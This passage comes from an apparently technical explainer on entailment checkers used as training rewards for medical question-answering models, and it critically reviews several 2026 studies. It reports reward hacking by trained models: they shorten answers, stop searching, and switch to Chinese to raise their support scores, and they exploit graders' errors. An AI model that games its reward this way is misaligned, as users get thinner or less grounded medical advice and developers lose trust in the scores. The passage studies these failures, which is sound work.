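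Non-significant results are at least as easy to misread. Suppose the velmitrin abstract reports heart attacks in 4 of 200 patients on the drug and 8 of 200 on placebo, and adds that the difference was not statistically significant.

| Claim | Correct label |
|---|---|
| "In this trial, fewer patients on velmitrin than on placebo had heart attacks." | Entailment |
| "Velmitrin halves the risk of heart attack." | Neutral |
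| "Velmitrin has no effect on the risk of heart attack." | Neutral |

The risk in the trial did halve, but with so few heart attacks the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 85% to an increase of about 60%. The trial therefore can't establish the second or third claim. A checker that relies only on the counts may accept the second, and one that relies only on the phrase "not significant" may accept the third.

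The benchmark may encourage the second kind of misreading. If a PubMedQA study found no significant benefit from statins, its conclusion is often treated as a "no", and the conversion then labels the claim that statins help as contradicted. A careful checker that answered "not enough information" would be marked wrong. Jin and colleagues do not report separately how often Med-V1 misreads associations or non-significant results, so a developer would have to test for this with examples like those in the table.

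PubMed labels many articles by type, which is how Jin and colleagues found the guidelines. As a partial safeguard, a filter could use these labels to require a randomized trial or a systematic review before it accepts a claim that a treatment works. It would need a different rule for rare side effects, because trials are often too small to detect them.

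## An entailment checker used as a training reward for medical answers

An evidence filter judges an answer after a model has written it. The same kind of checker can also score practice answers during training, so that the model learns to make claims its sources support. In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji and colleagues tried four checkers in this role. One labelled almost every claim neutral, so the model learned nothing from it, although a version of that checker had scored 81.2% on an earlier test.

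Ji and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the answering model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,513 medical questions. Qwen2.5-7B is a general language model with seven billion parameters, and it could search PubMed abstracts, textbooks and clinical reference articles before it answered. The model wrote several answers to each question, each answer received a score called a reward, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

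### From labels to a reward

The checker splits an answer into K atomic claims, labels each one against the retrieved text, and gives each label a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. A claim's value *s* is +1 for entailment, 0 for neutral and −1.5 for contradiction. The reward is then

φ = (*s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + … + *s*ₖ*p*ₖ) / K

reward = correctness × (1 + φ) + format penalty

The penalty applies only to answers that lack the required tags or have fewer than 50 characters. Contradictions weigh more than entailments because Ji and colleagues consider a claim that the evidence contradicts worse than an unverified one.

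Here is an invented answer about velmitrin with three claims:

| Claim | Label | Confidence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Velmitrin lowered HbA1c in adults with type 2 diabetes." | Entailment | 0.9 | +0.9 |
| "It also lowered their blood pressure." | Neutral | 0.8 | 0 |
| "It caused no nausea." | Contradiction | 0.6 | −0.9 |

The contributions add up to zero, so φ = 0 and the reward equals the correctness score. An answer with three neutral claims also has φ = 0, whatever the confidences are. The reward therefore treats an answer with one good claim and one false one the same as an answer with no verified claims.

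The model can get a higher reward by writing less. Without the claim about nausea, φ rises to 0.45, and with only the first claim it rises to 0.9. The correctness score is supposed to discourage this, but it does so only weakly. It weights an exact match with the reference answer at 0.58, word overlap (F1) at 0.25 and length at 0.17, and answers of 80 characters or more get full credit for length. Exact matches must be very rare when answers run to several hundred characters, and F1 averaged about 0.2. A typical answer would then score 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.167 ≈ 0.217, mostly for length. If cutting the answer to one claim halved its F1, the correctness score would fall only to 0.192, while the reward would rise from 0.217 to 0.192 × 1.9 ≈ 0.36.

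Ji and colleagues multiply the two parts of the reward instead of adding them, so that a well-supported wrong answer gets a reward of zero. The credit for length undermines this, because even an answer that shares no words with the reference can still get a reward above zero.

Training compares answers with each other, so the checker is useful only if φ differs between them. If every claim is neutral, the model learns from the correctness score alone. A checker that labelled every claim as entailed with full confidence would be just as useless, because it would double every answer's correctness score.

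### Four checkers, one training method

Two of the checkers used Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model. The program compared the probabilities Meditron gave to the three labels instead of asking it to write a verdict. In one version the program split answers into sentences, and in the other GPT-4o-mini split them into atomic claims. The third checker was PubMedBERT, an encoder with 110 million parameters, trained on MedNLI, the clinicians' dataset described earlier. It reached 84.1% accuracy on MedNLI's test set. In the fourth checker, GPT-4o-mini both split the answers and judged the claims, under instructions that discouraged neutral verdicts.

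The table shows results on 1,479 test questions. Answer quality is measured by BERTScore, which scores how close an answer's words are in meaning to those of a reference answer.

| Checker used in training | Answer quality | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 0.538 | – |
| Meditron, label probabilities | 0.599 | 0% |
| MedNLI classifier | 0.600 | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini splits, Meditron judges | 0.565 | 75.8% |
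| GPT-4o-mini | 0.591 | 86.1% |

The 0% is Meditron's own verdict. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same model's answers, it found support for 80.1% of the claims.

It is unclear which checker produced the 54.0%. The paper compares it directly with Meditron's own 0%, as if it came from the MedNLI classifier, but elsewhere states that GPT-4o-mini computed the support rates. If it came from GPT-4o-mini, the model trained with the MedNLI classifier made claims with less support than those of a model whose checker gave it no guidance. If it came from the classifier, it can't be compared with the 86.1% from GPT-4o-mini.

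### Why Meditron labelled almost everything neutral

Meditron labelled 97% to 99% of the claims neutral. To find out why, Ji and colleagues changed one part of the process at a time:

| Change, added to those above it | Claims labelled entailed |
|---|---|
| Original setup | 0% |
| Evidence of up to 768 tokens instead of 256 | 35.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into atomic claims | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini also judges the claims | 65.6–77.5% |

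With the shorter limit, the checker received only one or two sentences of the retrieved text. Splitting the answer by sentence also left several facts in one claim, and the text had to support all of them. Ji and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to a bias towards "neutral" in the label probabilities. They conclude that the collapse is specific to this scoring method, since the MedNLI classifier needed none of the changes.

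That conclusion seems too strong. Longer evidence alone raised the same scoring method's result from 0% to 35.7%, and "neutral" is the correct label when the supporting sentence has been cut off. But in a training run with the longer evidence, described in an appendix, Meditron still labelled at least 97% of claims neutral, so the cause is not fully settled.

The paper describes Meditron as accurate on balanced NLI tests and gives a figure of 81.2%, which comes from *MedRAGChecker*, an earlier paper by Ji and colleagues. The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures agreement with GPT-4.1 after they had trained Meditron to imitate GPT-4.1's labels. They did not do this training for the reward. Meditron's F1 in the earlier paper was 92.9 for neutral claims, 46.3 for entailed ones and 23.4 for contradicted ones, so most of the accuracy came from the neutral label. A developer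 who looked at the results for each label would have had some warning.

### Short answers and missing searches

GPT-4o-mini gave a varied signal, but the answering model learned to exploit it by shortening its answers to about a third of their former length, as expected from the arithmetic above. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, it replied in one sentence that this might not happen but the person should avoid eating them. The checker extracted only one claim from this answer and found support for it.

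A penalty for short answers made them longer, but the model then almost stopped searching and answered from memory. A bonus for searching fixed that, but the answers became short again. When the researchers limited the number of steps per question, the model began to answer mostly in Chinese. The English-language checker seems to have been less likely to mark Chinese answers as contradicted. An instruction to answer in English stopped this. With all the corrections, GPT-4o-mini's model reached an answer quality of 0.601 and a support rate of 100%.

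Ji and colleagues blame the strength of the signal and recommend a moderate one. By "strong" they mean that the checker often finds support, not that it is accurate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to accuracy instead. On medical and science questions, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel's judgements only 76% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked early, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, though it also exploited some of the grader's errors. That experiment used checklists of criteria rather than entailment, but it suggests that making a checker more accurate would help more than making it find support less often.

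### How much a difference of 0.009 can carry

The claim that moderate signals beat strong ones rests largely on a 0.009 difference in score between the model trained with the MedNLI classifier (0.600) and the one trained with GPT-4o-mini (0.591). The first model led on all four test sets, by 0.006 to 0.015, which supports the claim. But each figure comes from a single training run, and a second run with different random choices might reverse the order on all four sets at once. Ji and colleagues concede that the gap is within plausible noise.

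Their other results suggest that the noise is larger than the gap. In one experiment the model received the checker's verdicts but the reward did not use them, which should have nearly the same effect as a checker that labels everything neutral. That model scored 0.576, and the one trained with Meditron scored 0.599. The two runs also allowed different numbers of searches, but this changed the score by only about 0.006 elsewhere. Two almost equivalent rewards thus gave scores 0.023 apart, more than twice the gap.

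The order also depends on how much weight the checker has in the reward. The researchers halved and doubled φ:

| Weight of φ | MedNLI classifier | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 | 0.547 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.591 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.584 |

GPT-4o-mini did better at both other weights. The MedNLI classifier's results also vary by 0.069 with no steady trend, which looks more like chance than an effect of the weight.

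BERTScore is also a weak measure of medical answers because, like the vector search described earlier, it can give a statement and its opposite similar scores. Even if the 0.009 difference were reliable, it would be little evidence of which model gives safer advice.

### Results with other answering models

Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. For Qwen3-4B, two tables in the paper give different figures for some checkers, and this section includes both sets of figures.

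| Checker | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron, label probabilities | 0.599 | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| MedNLI classifier | 0.600 | 0.591 | 0.521 |
| GPT-4o-mini splits, Meditron judges | 0.565 | 0.542 or 0.555 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.591 | 0.582 or 0.565 | 0.437 |

The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the reward scored below the one trained with the MedNLI classifier every time, which is better evidence for that ranking than the 0.009 gap alone. On Llama, training with the GPT-4o-mini reward did very badly, and half of the outputs lacked the tags that mark an answer.

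But the MedNLI classifier never clearly beat Meditron, whose labels carried almost no information. It was 0.001 ahead on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.003 behind on Qwen3-4B and 0.076 behind on Llama. These experiments give no good evidence that rewarding entailment improves answers. Much of the improvement over the untrained model seems to come from the checking step itself, which got the model to produce complete answers in the right format. Only 58.6% of outputs had valid answer tags when the model was trained with search alone, compared with 98.9% when Meditron's uninformative checks were added.

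### Test accuracy and a system's own claims

Developers of evidence filters cannot rely on test-set accuracy to predict how a checker will label a particular system's claims. If GPT-4o-mini was right that 80.1% of the claims in one model's answers had support, a filter that used Meditron's labels would have discarded all of those supported claims. A developer who knew only the 81.2% test accuracy would have expected about one error in five.

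The distribution of the MedNLI classifier's labels can also change with the answering model. The support rate was 54.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 85.3% for Qwen3-4B. The paper describes these as the same pairs of claim and evidence, but each model wrote its own answers, so the claims must have differed. The support rate can't show whether Qwen3-4B stayed closer to its sources or wrote in a style that the classifier is more likely to label as supported.

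A developer can easily test a checker for collapse before using it by running it on a few hundred claims from the system's real answers, with the retrieved passages cut to the length used in practice, and counting the labels. If almost all the labels are the same, something is probably wrong with the checker, the claims or the evidence. A mixture of labels doesn't show that the checker works, because labelling claims at random would also produce one. People still have to review some claims with each label, and repeat the review when the answering model changes.

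### Other medical systems with entailment rewards

Two other studies measured the effect on support more directly, with more encouraging results. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to read the records of intensive-care patients and propose five heart diagnoses with reasons. Their checker, a PubMedBERT model trained on MultiNLI and MedNLI, scored the reasons against each section of the record by subtracting the probability of contradiction from that of entailment. The system added the score furthest from zero to separate rewards for correct diagnoses and valid format.

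Training Llama-3.2-3B with the entailment reward raised the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported from 31.8% to 61.6%, and raised F1 for the top three diagnoses from 37.0 to 54.5. Training without the entailment reward brought F1 to 57.5, so the reward does not explain the F1 gain. Adding it raised the average support score from 56.4 to 77.0 out of 100 but lowered F1 by three points. On two Gemma models, it lowered F1 by about three and five points.

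The checker that gave the rewards also computed those support scores, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that this checker scores highly. Tamo and colleagues tested this with a second NLI model that was not used in training. Across five answering models, the share of correct and supported diagnoses rose by 5 to 30 points when scored by the training checker, but by 1 to 16 points when scored by the second. They suggest that the second model was stricter because it lacked medical training. Some of the difference could equally come from the answering models exploiting the first checker's errors, and only human review would show how much.

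*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) made the rule much stricter. Its model, also built on Qwen2.5-7B, must cite a retrieved text for each claim. A correct answer earns credit for accuracy only if every claim has an entailment probability above 0.7 with at least one of its own citations. The checker, a version of DeBERTa, was 89.3% accurate on medical pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Claims uncited or unsupported |
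|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Then rewards for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Then rewards for correctness and average entailment, without the strict rule | 75.0% | 12.8% |
| Then the full reward, with the strict rule | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding a model only for correct answers nearly doubled the share of bad claims. In one example, the model recommended the right diabetes drug but credited it with a 38% reduction in major cardiovascular events. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% reduction was in deaths from cardiovascular disease.

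The claims in the table were judged by GPT-5.5, not the training checker. Two physicians reviewed 300 of them and found a similarly large gap. The figures are averages over three training runs, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same results. These results are much stronger evidence than BERTScore that an entailment reward can improve support, at least on exam-style questions where the program can check exactly whether an answer is right.

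The full reward does not seem to have encouraged very short answers, although requiring every claim to pass could do so, because each added claim is another chance for a false rejection. The score for covering the evidence that physicians considered important was 82.6 with the full reward, compared with 58.7 with correctness rewards alone. However, doubling the weight of the entailment score made answers vaguer and lowered accuracy by about one point.

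Chen, Zhang and Cai also replaced the retrieved texts with texts for other questions. Accuracy fell by 16.6 points for the model trained with the full reward, but by 5.2 points for the model rewarded only for correct answers. The first model evidently used its sources, while the second answered mostly from memory and added citations. Relying on sources also makes a model more prone to errors when the search fails.

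Systems can also guard against overly long answers. *G-CARL* (2026), which trains a model to explain patients' medical reports, checks separately whether each claim is supported and whether it is relevant to the report. Without the relevance check, the model could increase its reward by adding true statements that don't help the patient.

Checking claims during training is slow because a single round can produce thousands of them. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose checker searches clinical guidelines and other sources for each claim. The system reuses an earlier verdict when a new claim has nearly the same meaning, which cuts the number of searches by about 85%. But it could match two claims that differ only in the dose of a drug, and apply the verdict on a safe dose to a dangerous one. The developers acknowledge this problem and use a separate step to reduce such errors.
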